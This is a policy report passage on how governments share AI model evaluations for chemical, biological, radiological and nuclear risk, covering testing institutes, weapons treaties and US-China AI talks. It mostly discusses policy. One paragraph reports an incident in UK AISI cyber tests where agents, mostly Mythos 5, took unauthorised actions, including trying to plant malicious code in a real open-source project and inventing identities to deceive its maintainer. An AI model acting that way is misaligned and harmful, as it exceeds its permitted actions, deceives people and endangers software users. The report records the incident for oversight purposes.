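An institute can share its conclusions, its methods or its raw results, such as transcripts and individual scores, either under a standing agreement or case by case. Governments can also divide the subjects between them, or go further and accept another state's test in place of their own. The table shows how far each of these practices is publicly known to have progressed. Governments may well exchange more in private, particularly the United States and Britain.

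| Form of cooperation | In place | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Published American and British summaries on single models | Regular exchange of safety results among Network members |
| Methods | Network guidance on automated tests; shared British software | Exchange of CBRN methods among intelligence partners |
| Raw results | Transcripts shared in the third joint exercise, none on CBRN | Secure protocols for sensitive results |
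| Standing agreements | American and British memorandum on AI testing, April 2024 | Formal membership tiers and a secretariat for the Network |
| Case-by-case cooperation | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3; the Korean and Singaporean exercise | More small groups formed for one project |
| Division by domain | Singapore led on leaks and fraud, Britain on hacking | A similar division for the four types of weapon |
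| Recognition of another state's test | No public example | Compatible procedures that would make recognition easier |

Methods are the easiest thing to share. UK AISI offers its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Using the same software lets institutes read each other's logs and repeat a run without rebuilding it from scratch, although their tests may still differ.

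How much detail an ally needs depends on how it will use the finding. A health ministry deciding whether to tighten DNA order screening may need only the conclusion, while a testing institute that wants to check how the model's answers were graded needs the test transcripts.

Institutes also need raw results to pool their studies, which could be the most valuable form of cooperation. In the 2025 virology trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished the whole series of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, but the trial had only 153. Few institutes could pay for a laboratory study four times as large, but four of them could each recruit 160 people for the same harmless tasks and combine the results. They would first compare the AI and internet groups within each country, so that they did not mistake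 a difference in schooling between Kenya and Japan, for example, for an effect of the model.

Dividing the work makes most sense for nuclear weapons, because only three of the ten members (Britain, France and the United States) have weapons programmes of their own. Britain and the United States can exchange nuclear weapons information under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, although neither has said publicly that it uses the agreement for AI evaluations. The other members could receive something like the list of warning signs that American nuclear specialists gave Anthropic, which was useful without revealing how a weapon works.

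Recognizing an ally's test results saves the most work and requires the most trust. If the European AI Office accepted a British biology test, the developer would not have to go through a second one, and scarce specialists could move on to another model. But any mistake in the test would affect every government that relied on it. If a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a real danger, two such tests would both miss it one time in 25 if they were independent. Two institutes using the same questions and software aren't fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A reasonable compromise would be to accept an ally's result but repeat a random part of the test, or all of it if the result is close to a threshold.

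Standing agreements are attractive because a tester who finds something alarming shouldn't have to negotiate who may hear about it. But the April 2024 memorandum did not protect British access two years later. A better agreement would specify which findings partners must share, who may read them, and how many days a government may withhold a model or result before it must explain why.

### Why governments hold back

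Classification limits the number of possible partners. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might best share methods for national security tests only where their governments already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. Four of the Network's members, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A group limited to that alliance would exclude Japan and South Korea, which have their own security ties with the United States, and the European AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers of any member. Testers can reduce the problem by writing an unclassified conclusion alongside the classified report, instead of trying to extract one months later.

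Adan and colleagues expect some companies to be less willing to make a voluntary agreement with an institute if they know it will pass the results to others. Details of a model's design, or of how testers got its best performance, could help a competitor in the receiving country. The simplest solution is for the access agreement to include a short list of things the institute may always tell its partners, such as whether the model crossed a threshold. A company that objected to the list would then have to say so before testing began.

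Export controls can hinder cooperation even when the company and both institutes want it. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule that broad would exclude a British chemist working with colleagues in an American laboratory. Officials could avoid this by giving named testers from allied institutes a standing exemption.

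Some members also have far more money and staff than others. Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would vote and see everything the Network shares. Associate members would join working groups and get selected material. Observers, such as universities and companies, would contribute to particular projects. Joint funding would help poorer members take part.

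Tiers would let the better-protected institutes exchange sensitive results without waiting for the rest. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, they could also create resentment if a country is placed in a lower tier than it expected. Kenya's role in the third exercise suggests a way to reduce that resentment, since it contributed tasks, tools and translations without needing a secret laboratory. Kenya could do the same for harmless chemistry or biology tasks, and would then know much better how to interpret the results.

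Leaks and accidents are another concern. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident that mostly involved Mythos 5. Ticong reports that researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards.

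A government would reasonably want to know about an incident like this before sending sensitive CBRN questions to a partner. AISI handled the aftermath well. It published an account, and it says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped it tighten its security. Adan and colleagues want the Network to develop secure protocols for exchanging technical details, modelled on those used by national financial intelligence units. For the most sensitive material, it may be safer to have a partner's staff read it at the institute.

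### A 2024 plan for early warning

Someone must report a finding to a government before it can reach an ally. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a system for this in the United States, based on how security researchers report software flaws. They usually tell the software company about a serious flaw privately, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear about it.

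The paper's version has three roles. "Finders", such as company staff or outside evaluators, report a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", the agencies that can respond to the danger. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public. In one of the paper's two examples, an open-source biological design tool is improved and becomes noticeably better at designing pathogens. Early reports allow the government to follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures.

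O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps that hindered sharing findings among allied governments. Two and a half years later, none has fully closed, and two may have widened for CBRN.

- **Evaluation.** Testers lacked reliable methods and an agreed definition of a dangerous capability. Methods have improved a lot, but governments still have no common CBRN threshold. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper complained that definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues added that unclear definitions could lead companies to report too much or too little.
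- **Reporting.** Finders had several reasons to keep quiet. President Biden's 2023 order at least required some developers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it. The EU and California now require reports of serious incidents, and Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An incident report usually comes after something has gone wrong, though. A model could cross a biological threshold in a company's laboratory without causing any incident.
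- **Coordination.** The paper asked Congress to name a single coordinator, and Congress hasn't done so. The testing centre at NIST deals with companies on CBRN, while the National Security Agency decides which models the White House framework covers.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned some of the risks. Homeland Security had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction in 2024, but has since closed it and moved its staff elsewhere.

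The design is still good, and it would work better for biology than the comparison with software suggests. Health agencies need months or years to prepare, so an early private warning is more valuable to them than to a software company, which can often fix a flaw in days and needs only a short delay before publication.

The paper's main omission is other countries. All seven of its recommendations are for American institutions or AI developers, so an ally would hear of a danger only if the coordinator chose to pass it on. The coordinator could instead tell trusted foreign institutes by default, within a few days, unless a named official objected in writing. For a model like Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish the weights eleven days after launch, a warning that took a month would come too late to affect the release.

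## Bring in the weapons treaties and the United Nations

A warning shared among ten governments leaves out most countries. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover nearly every country, including Russia, China, Iran and dozens of states that will probably never have an AI testing institute. Members' diplomats already meet regularly to discuss these weapons and have begun to discuss AI.

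Negotiators wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) mainly to stop governments from making weapons, and neither treaty bans an AI model that could teach someone dangerous chemistry or biology. But both require each member to prevent people on its territory from making these weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, puts a similar duty on every UN member and includes nuclear weapons. Without a new treaty, a government could treat the testing of AI models as part of these duties and describe it in its reports to the UN.

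### The OPCW has inspectors and has studied AI

The CWC has the stronger institution of the two. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical sites and has overseen the destruction of members' declared stockpiles. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), this inspection can begin at very short notice and the accused state cannot refuse it.

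In 2025 a temporary group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board spent a year working on AI. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and were academics, people from the chemical and technology industries, and members of the board. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three main meetings, in Shanghai. Few other projects on AI and weapons have had support from both the United States and China.

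The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March. It concludes that AI tools already speed up ordinary chemical research and that people could misuse them to design or alter toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. The group was particularly interested in automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. Inspectors rely partly on visible signs of a weapons programme, and a project that needs fewer skilled chemists on site may produce fewer of those signs.

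Many of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. The group wants software to digitise and organise members' declarations, with an expert reviewing every record. It also wants the organisation to hire data scientists and train inspectors in simulated chemical plants. Other recommendations deal with misuse. OPCW staff would keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that don't require an identity check. They would also work with members on a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Countries with advanced AI would "twin" with countries that have less experience.

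None of the 16 would have the OPCW measure how much a general-purpose model helps an attacker, or set a threshold for such help. This is a gap, because OPCW staff know far more about chemical weapons than most AI evaluators do.

The group suggests exploring AI tools that could find dangerous chemicals, and ways of making them, that the treaty's control lists miss. Officials could use the results to improve the lists, but the results would also be an information hazard, because an attacker who obtained a copy could use them to make weapons. The OPCW has 193 members, and one of them, Syria, kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, so the organisation would need to decide, before producing any results, who may read them.

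### The BWC has no inspectors

The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members but no organisation to verify that they comply. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in its support unit in 2024. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people, and Western governments learned its extent only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that a country could still hide weapons work at undeclared sites, and they worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets.

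Members are instead supposed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026), only 60 members have done so every year since 2020, and 35 had never submitted one by mid-2025. SIPRI attributes this mostly to staff shortages and the burden of collecting information from several ministries, rather than to political resistance. AI could ease this burden by drafting the forms and flagging contradictions with the previous year's report, provided an official checks the result.

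Since 2022 a working group of BWC members has been negotiating a package of improvements. The most relevant to AI is a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. Under the draft of August 2026, its experts would act as individuals rather than represent their governments, and members would get an annual report. The mechanism could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious choice for one of the first. IAP, a network of science academies, held a trial run in Trieste in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries practised giving this kind of advice on AI. They stressed that the review would have to be continuous. The UN's disarmament research institute has held further discussions of the idea (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*).

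CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account of the August talks, reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end. That figure makes success look closer than it was, because members' acceptance of each paragraph depends on their accepting the whole document, which a single country can block.

The remaining disputes have little to do with AI. One of the hardest is about trade. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons. Delegates also disagreed about who may donate money and how many later decisions should need consensus. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had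 objected to the direction of the talks in recent sessions.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he listed what the convention lacks: a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance. He asked the delegates to agree on measures that week so that a review conference in 2027 could put them into effect without delay (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The following review conference is not due until 2032, and developers will have released many more generations of models by then.

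A successful agreement would give 189 countries a common source of advice on what other people's tests mean, but it would not produce any tests itself. The advice would be useful to a health ministry that has nobody qualified to read a model evaluation. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures under the convention to cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled ones and attacks on agriculture.

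### The American offer of AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The announcement surprised specialists in the convention. The United States had resisted most verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

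Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a longtime observer of BWC meetings, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no background document accompanied it. At the working group in December 2025, American diplomats held a lunchtime side event on the 15th instead of submitting a paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question.

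Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help members complete their yearly reports, notice worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. In August 2026 the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. No detailed plan for the system appears to have been published.

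A system of this kind could search scientific papers, satellite images and members' reports for signs of a hidden programme. SIPRI doubts that the results would be reliable, because much of the data is incomplete and peaceful research often looks like forbidden research. Real programmes are also rare, so false alarms would far outnumber real finds, as they could with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If 50,000 laboratories do relevant work and the system wrongly flags 1% of them, about 500 innocent laboratories would need inspecting, and the BWC has no inspectors.

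Members would also argue about the system itself. A government accused on the basis of the system's findings would want to know who had chosen the data and trained the model, and the convention has no procedure for settling those questions. Iran or China would hardly accept findings from a system built by an American company.

Fluegel agrees that AI won't solve verification but thinks diplomats should use the political opening anyway. He suggests that the United States supply poorer members with AI tools for medical research and their yearly reports, which would suit Trump's wish to export American technology. This project is much smaller than the one Trump announced but more promising, since SIPRI's figures suggest that many members fail to report because they lack the staff.

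### Nuclear inspectors count material, not software

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they find at its nuclear sites. These safeguards do not cover software, advice, or most of the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use, so they would do little to prevent an AI model from helping someone plan a radiological attack.

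There is no public sign that the IAEA evaluates AI models for the help they could give a weapons programme. Its published work on AI mostly concerns other topics. SIPRI cites a 2025 IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy, and research on using machine learning to review video from safeguards cameras.

The IAEA would not be a good place for the most sensitive tests, because realistic questions about weapon design would have to stay secret even from most of its member states. But its staff could advise national testers on whether a model helps someone evade safeguards or obtain material that governments control. They could also tell testers when an alarming answer describes something that existing controls would stop.

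### What fourteen organisations asked governments to do

The non-profit INHR, which has offices in Geneva and the United States, drew up the most detailed recommendations to come out around the BWC meetings of December 2025. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came from a dialogue that INHR runs with the think tank CNAS. Fourteen organisations endorsed it. The endorsers include INHR itself, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India, but no governments. CNAS staff helped draft the document, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing documents.

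The recommendations cover highly capable general-purpose and biological models. This is broader than the Seoul commitments, which leave out specialised tools. The organisations considered only harm that could have a global impact, so a poisoning that affected one building would fall outside their scope.

They make 20 requests of governments, which include:

- setting standards for safety evaluations before release, with thresholds based on what a model can do
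- building the capacity to test models inside government, and using safe proxy experiments where a real one could create something dangerous
- testing models together with the robots and other tools they operate, instead of one model at a time
- considering limits on open release for some models, such as those trained on a lot of sensitive biological data
- requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers
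- naming one agency in each country as the official technical contact for other governments
- sharing information about threats across borders, and considering a scientific advice process for the BWC

The official contact is the most practical of these. A British tester who found a biological risk in a Chinese open-weight model would currently have no obvious office in Beijing to call. Governments could name such offices in a few weeks without agreeing on anything else.

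The document is weaker on commitments. Several of its requests are only for governments to consider a measure, and it contains no numerical threshold or deadline. This is probably because the text had to be acceptable to American, Chinese and Russian organisations. Their agreement is still useful evidence that specialists in rival countries can describe the problem in the same terms, even if their governments have not.

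### Shared tests and the UN's scientific panel

In *Beyond the Binary*, a study of open-weight models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that specialists in fields such as chemical weapons help AI institutes write threat models and benchmarks. They suggest that the institutes build in expert advice by setting up something similar to the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body. They also suggest pairing institutes with national security agencies, so that the institutes can turn secret findings into guidance that other countries can use.

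The treaty bodies could go further and host some of the shared tests. The OPCW already runs a similar exercise for chemistry laboratories. It sends the same samples to laboratories in many countries, grades how well each one identifies the chemicals, and uses the results to decide which laboratories may analyse real evidence. For AI testers, it could send 100 harmless chemistry transcripts to every institute that wanted to take part and compare the marks they gave. If one institute passed 70 and the others about 50, everyone would know to treat its other scores with caution. Institutes in Brazil or India, which are outside the Network, could join on equal terms.

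Dangerous question sets do not belong in a body like the OPCW. Nearly every state has a right to take part in it, including some that other members accuse of using chemical weapons, and the organisation would find it hard to share material with some members and withhold it from others. A shared threat assessment has the same problem, although a short public version could describe broad trends.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also created two bodies for AI in general: a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

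The panel could explain to every government which public findings on AI's CBRN risks are solid and which are disputed, as climate scientists do for climate research. The *International AI Safety Report* already does much of this, but more countries may accept an account from a UN panel. The panel has no laboratories and no power to demand access to a model. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it would be awkward for the panel to address a state's own weapons programme.

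The dialogue is most useful to countries that use AI models but don't test them. They could press the testing countries to publish at least which models they have examined and whether each crossed a threshold. American officials are unlikely to welcome much more than that. In the same week as Trump's speech, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected combined governance of AI and said the way forward lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations" (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

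### Would an agency for AI work like the nuclear one?

Others want a new institution with real powers. One common proposal is an agency modelled on the IAEA that would set safety standards, inspect developers and report violations. Another is a conditional AI safety treaty. Governments would agree in advance to require outside audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and AI safety institutes could pause its development if the audits showed an unacceptable risk.

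Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements to see what such institutions could learn: the IAEA, the OPCW, the BWC, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls. They conclude that AI agreements will need strong verification. Their cases also suggest which methods would and would not work for testing models.

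| Feature | Past example | Use in testing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting items | IAEA records of nuclear material | Poor, because people can copy a model without anything going missing |
| Inspection at short notice | CWC challenge inspections | Good for a model that a company keeps on its own computers; too late for published weights |
| Watching from a distance | Satellites under START | May reveal a large data centre, but not what its models can do |
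| Updating lists by consensus | Wassenaar control lists, where Russia has impeded updates | Too slow for test questions |
| Reserved seats for advanced countries | 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board | Good, since the United States and China would probably insist on it |
| Benefits for members | OPCW training and IAEA help with nuclear energy | Good; members could get training and testing software |
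| Referral to the UN Security Council | Syria's use of chemical weapons | Poor when a permanent member protects the accused state |

The first row shows the most serious problem for an agency designed like the nuclear one. If a plant receives 100 tonnes of uranium and can account for only 99, inspectors know to look for the missing tonne. But if an employee copies a dangerous AI model onto a few disks, the company still has the original and its records show no loss. An agency could therefore confirm that a model had passed a test, but never that no untested copy or altered version existed elsewhere.

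Copying also has an advantage, because five institutes can test identical copies of a model on the same day, while inspectors cannot give the same warhead to five countries at once. The institutes can check that their copies match by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. For a closed model, the developer would have to let testers compute the hash on its own computers. SIPRI describes a similar use of hashes to show that nobody has changed a treaty document, without revealing what it contains. An institute could also publish the hash of its secret questions and cut-offs before a test, then let a trusted partner confirm afterwards that it had not changed them.

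The dual-use problem is also easier to handle for models than for laboratories. A BWC inspector who finds equipment that could produce either a vaccine or a weapon has to judge what its owner intends, while someone testing a model only has to measure what it can do. The difficulty would return if a treaty banned AI "for weapons purposes", because the same model might help both a drug company and an attacker. Negotiators would do better to agree on capabilities and the safeguards each requires.

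The enforcement record of weapons treaties is discouraging for both proposals. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors later confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 deal that limited its programme, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Verification worked under both agreements until a government withdrew its support.

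A conditional treaty is the more attractive of the two because a doubtful government could sign it knowing that the heaviest duties would apply only if the danger proved real. But whether those duties applied would depend on the test that triggers them. Two sound tests of 100 questions can easily put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold, and a government that wanted to protect its leading company would dispute the scoring. A limit based on computing power would also miss most specialised biological models, which developers can train with far less of it than a leading chatbot needs.

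For these reasons, comparable tests need to come before a treaty that relies on them. Critics such as Lewis have separate doubts about any formal agreement. A few governments could run a trial cheaply by choosing one harmless chemistry test, fixing a threshold and publishing what each of them would do if a model crossed it. Their institutes could then run the test on the next large open-weight model and check whether their results agree before its developer releases the weights.

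## Keep a channel open between rival states

A trial among a few friendly governments would be fairly easy to arrange. But the United States and China build most of the world's strongest models, and neither trusts the other with its test results. In September 2026 they took the much smaller step of agreeing on a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

### What Washington and Beijing announced

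American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, according to The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Chinese officials seemed to value the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans wanted to manage security risks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not cover the help a model might give someone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

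Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *Bessent* (2026), a repost of his remarks on the blog Awesome Capital. No official seems to have come closer in public to naming CBRN risk, though Bessent may have been thinking of hackers. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the Treasury was then helping the largest American banks patch weaknesses that new models might find.

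On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Finance and trade officials were therefore running the talks and would need help from other departments to discuss a pathogen or a nerve agent.

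Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the results on 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same two things but called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials continued to call the technology AI.

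The name could affect what the channel covers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Few people would apply that term to a specialised protein-design tool, even one that could help someone make a toxin.

Neither government announced a binding duty, a deadline for sending an alert or a penalty for failing to send one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. No published account of the agreement connects it with CBRN weapons. The leaders did discuss nuclear weapons, but in connection with Iran, which they agreed must never have them (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree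 to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That comparison could include tests for biological and chemical risk, but he is not reported to have mentioned them. A week later, the governments had still not announced a date.

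Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). At the wider summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase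 appears in neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, the leaders' conversation may have replaced the November round, or the round may have been postponed. If the round took place, it has produced no public result on CBRN risk. The understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a private person from getting dangerous help from a model.

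### What an incident channel could carry

Officials have outlined the channel but have not said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information.

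According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety China, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. She also mentions biosecurity directly, which the officials have not done in public.

| Possible content | What officials have said | What analysts and non-profits propose |
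|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Either government could quickly report a serious incident involving its models | Shared criteria for when to report and how to respond (LaRoche) |
| Contact point | Nothing on who would staff the channel | One named agency in each country (INHR) |
| Words for severity | Nothing published | Talks on terminology and risk frameworks (the Tsinghua scholar) |
| Questions about a released model | The dialogue may compare reviews before deployment | Limited technical exchanges (Chan); exchanges on evaluation methods (the Tsinghua scholar) |

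Governments have solved this kind of problem before, with nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl in 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification, which both China and the United States joined. A government must report an accident if radioactive material could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The International Atomic Energy Agency later helped create a seven-level scale for rating how severe an accident is. An official on duty can therefore work out whether to report an accident and how to rate it without waiting for a minister.

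AI has no equivalent of radiation crossing a border, so negotiators would have to choose which events to report. For CBRN risk, these might include the theft of an unreleased model with strong biological abilities, a long failure of the safeguards on a widely used model, or the arrest of an attacker who had relied on a model from the other country. Theft is the most awkward of these, because a government that suspected the other of being the thief would be unlikely to report it through the channel, or would use the channel mainly to make an accusation.

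Bessent seems to have meant that each government would report incidents involving its own models. That would exclude a likely CBRN case, in which American testers find a danger in a Chinese open-weight model. A test result may not count as an incident either, since nobody has yet misused anything. If the two governments agreed to include such findings, a message might read:

> An open-weight model published on 3 March exceeded our threshold for biological risk after our testers removed its safeguards. We rate this as serious. We know of no attempt to misuse it. Has your government tested the model? Could the developer delay the larger version planned for April? Our duty officer can take questions at any hour.

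The message contains no score, topic or test question, but it would give Chinese officials enough information to call the developer before the next release if they knew what the Americans meant by "serious".

A channel also needs somebody willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way if political leaders had to approve every reply. Technical staff who had exchanged a few routine messages, including test alerts, would probably find it easier to reply in a crisis.

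### Why test results are harder to exchange

A warning reveals much less than a test result about what a country's best models can do. Suppose an unreleased American model scores 85% on a classified biology test and the best Chinese model scores 60%. If American officials shared both scores, Chinese officials would learn how far behind their developers were and that the American model might be worth stealing. The 60% alone would be hard to interpret. A breakdown by topic would be at least as risky to share with a rival as to publish.

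The questions also reveal any secret science they contain and suggest which attacks a government is worried about. Gaps in the questions suggest which attacks it may have failed to consider.

The receiving government also cannot easily check a result. A state could make its own model look weak by testing it with the safeguards on, or exaggerate the danger of a rival's open-weight model to frighten off customers. The American testing centre openly promotes American interests, so Chinese officials would have reason to distrust its findings, and American officials would distrust Chinese findings at least as much.

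The American and Chinese governments are tightening control over AI technology. In September, American officials withheld new models even from British testers. EconoTimes reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export-control list, partly to keep AI from spreading improperly, though the ministries say normal international exchanges could continue.

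The least revealing exchange would be the same trial that friendly governments could run, a harmless chemistry test on an open-weight model. Each country would find out whether the other tests competently without learning anything about its unreleased models. This would be useful to know before either received an alarming message from the other.

### Why Lewis doubts a formal agreement

About a month before the Washington summit, James Lewis wrote for the think tank CEPA that an agreement on AI and biological weapons would require three conditions, none of which he thinks is met: the parties must see the same threat, they must all want to act on it, and there must be few of them.

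Lewis's model is Cold War arms control. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had badly frightened them, so they had a common fear to negotiate about. AI has produced no comparable shock. Lewis thought that neither China nor Russia would discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that Chinese leaders believed they could manage the risks without pausing development. He considers the United Nations too large a forum to start with. Talks between Washington and Beijing alone would be simpler, but he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to take part. He would also keep company executives from negotiating as the equals of states.

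He suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. In past talks on conventional weapons, he writes, Chinese diplomats took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not their own. The concern also applies to AI. While American models are ahead, they will reach any new capability threshold first. A limit on publishing open weights would heavily restrict Chinese developers. Each government could therefore propose a reasonable-sounding rule that mostly restrained the other, and a fair agreement would probably need both kinds of rule.

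At the September summit, China agreed to talk, which weakens one part of Lewis's argument. But it agreed to no limits, as he would have predicted. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes a similar judgement from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University. She thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

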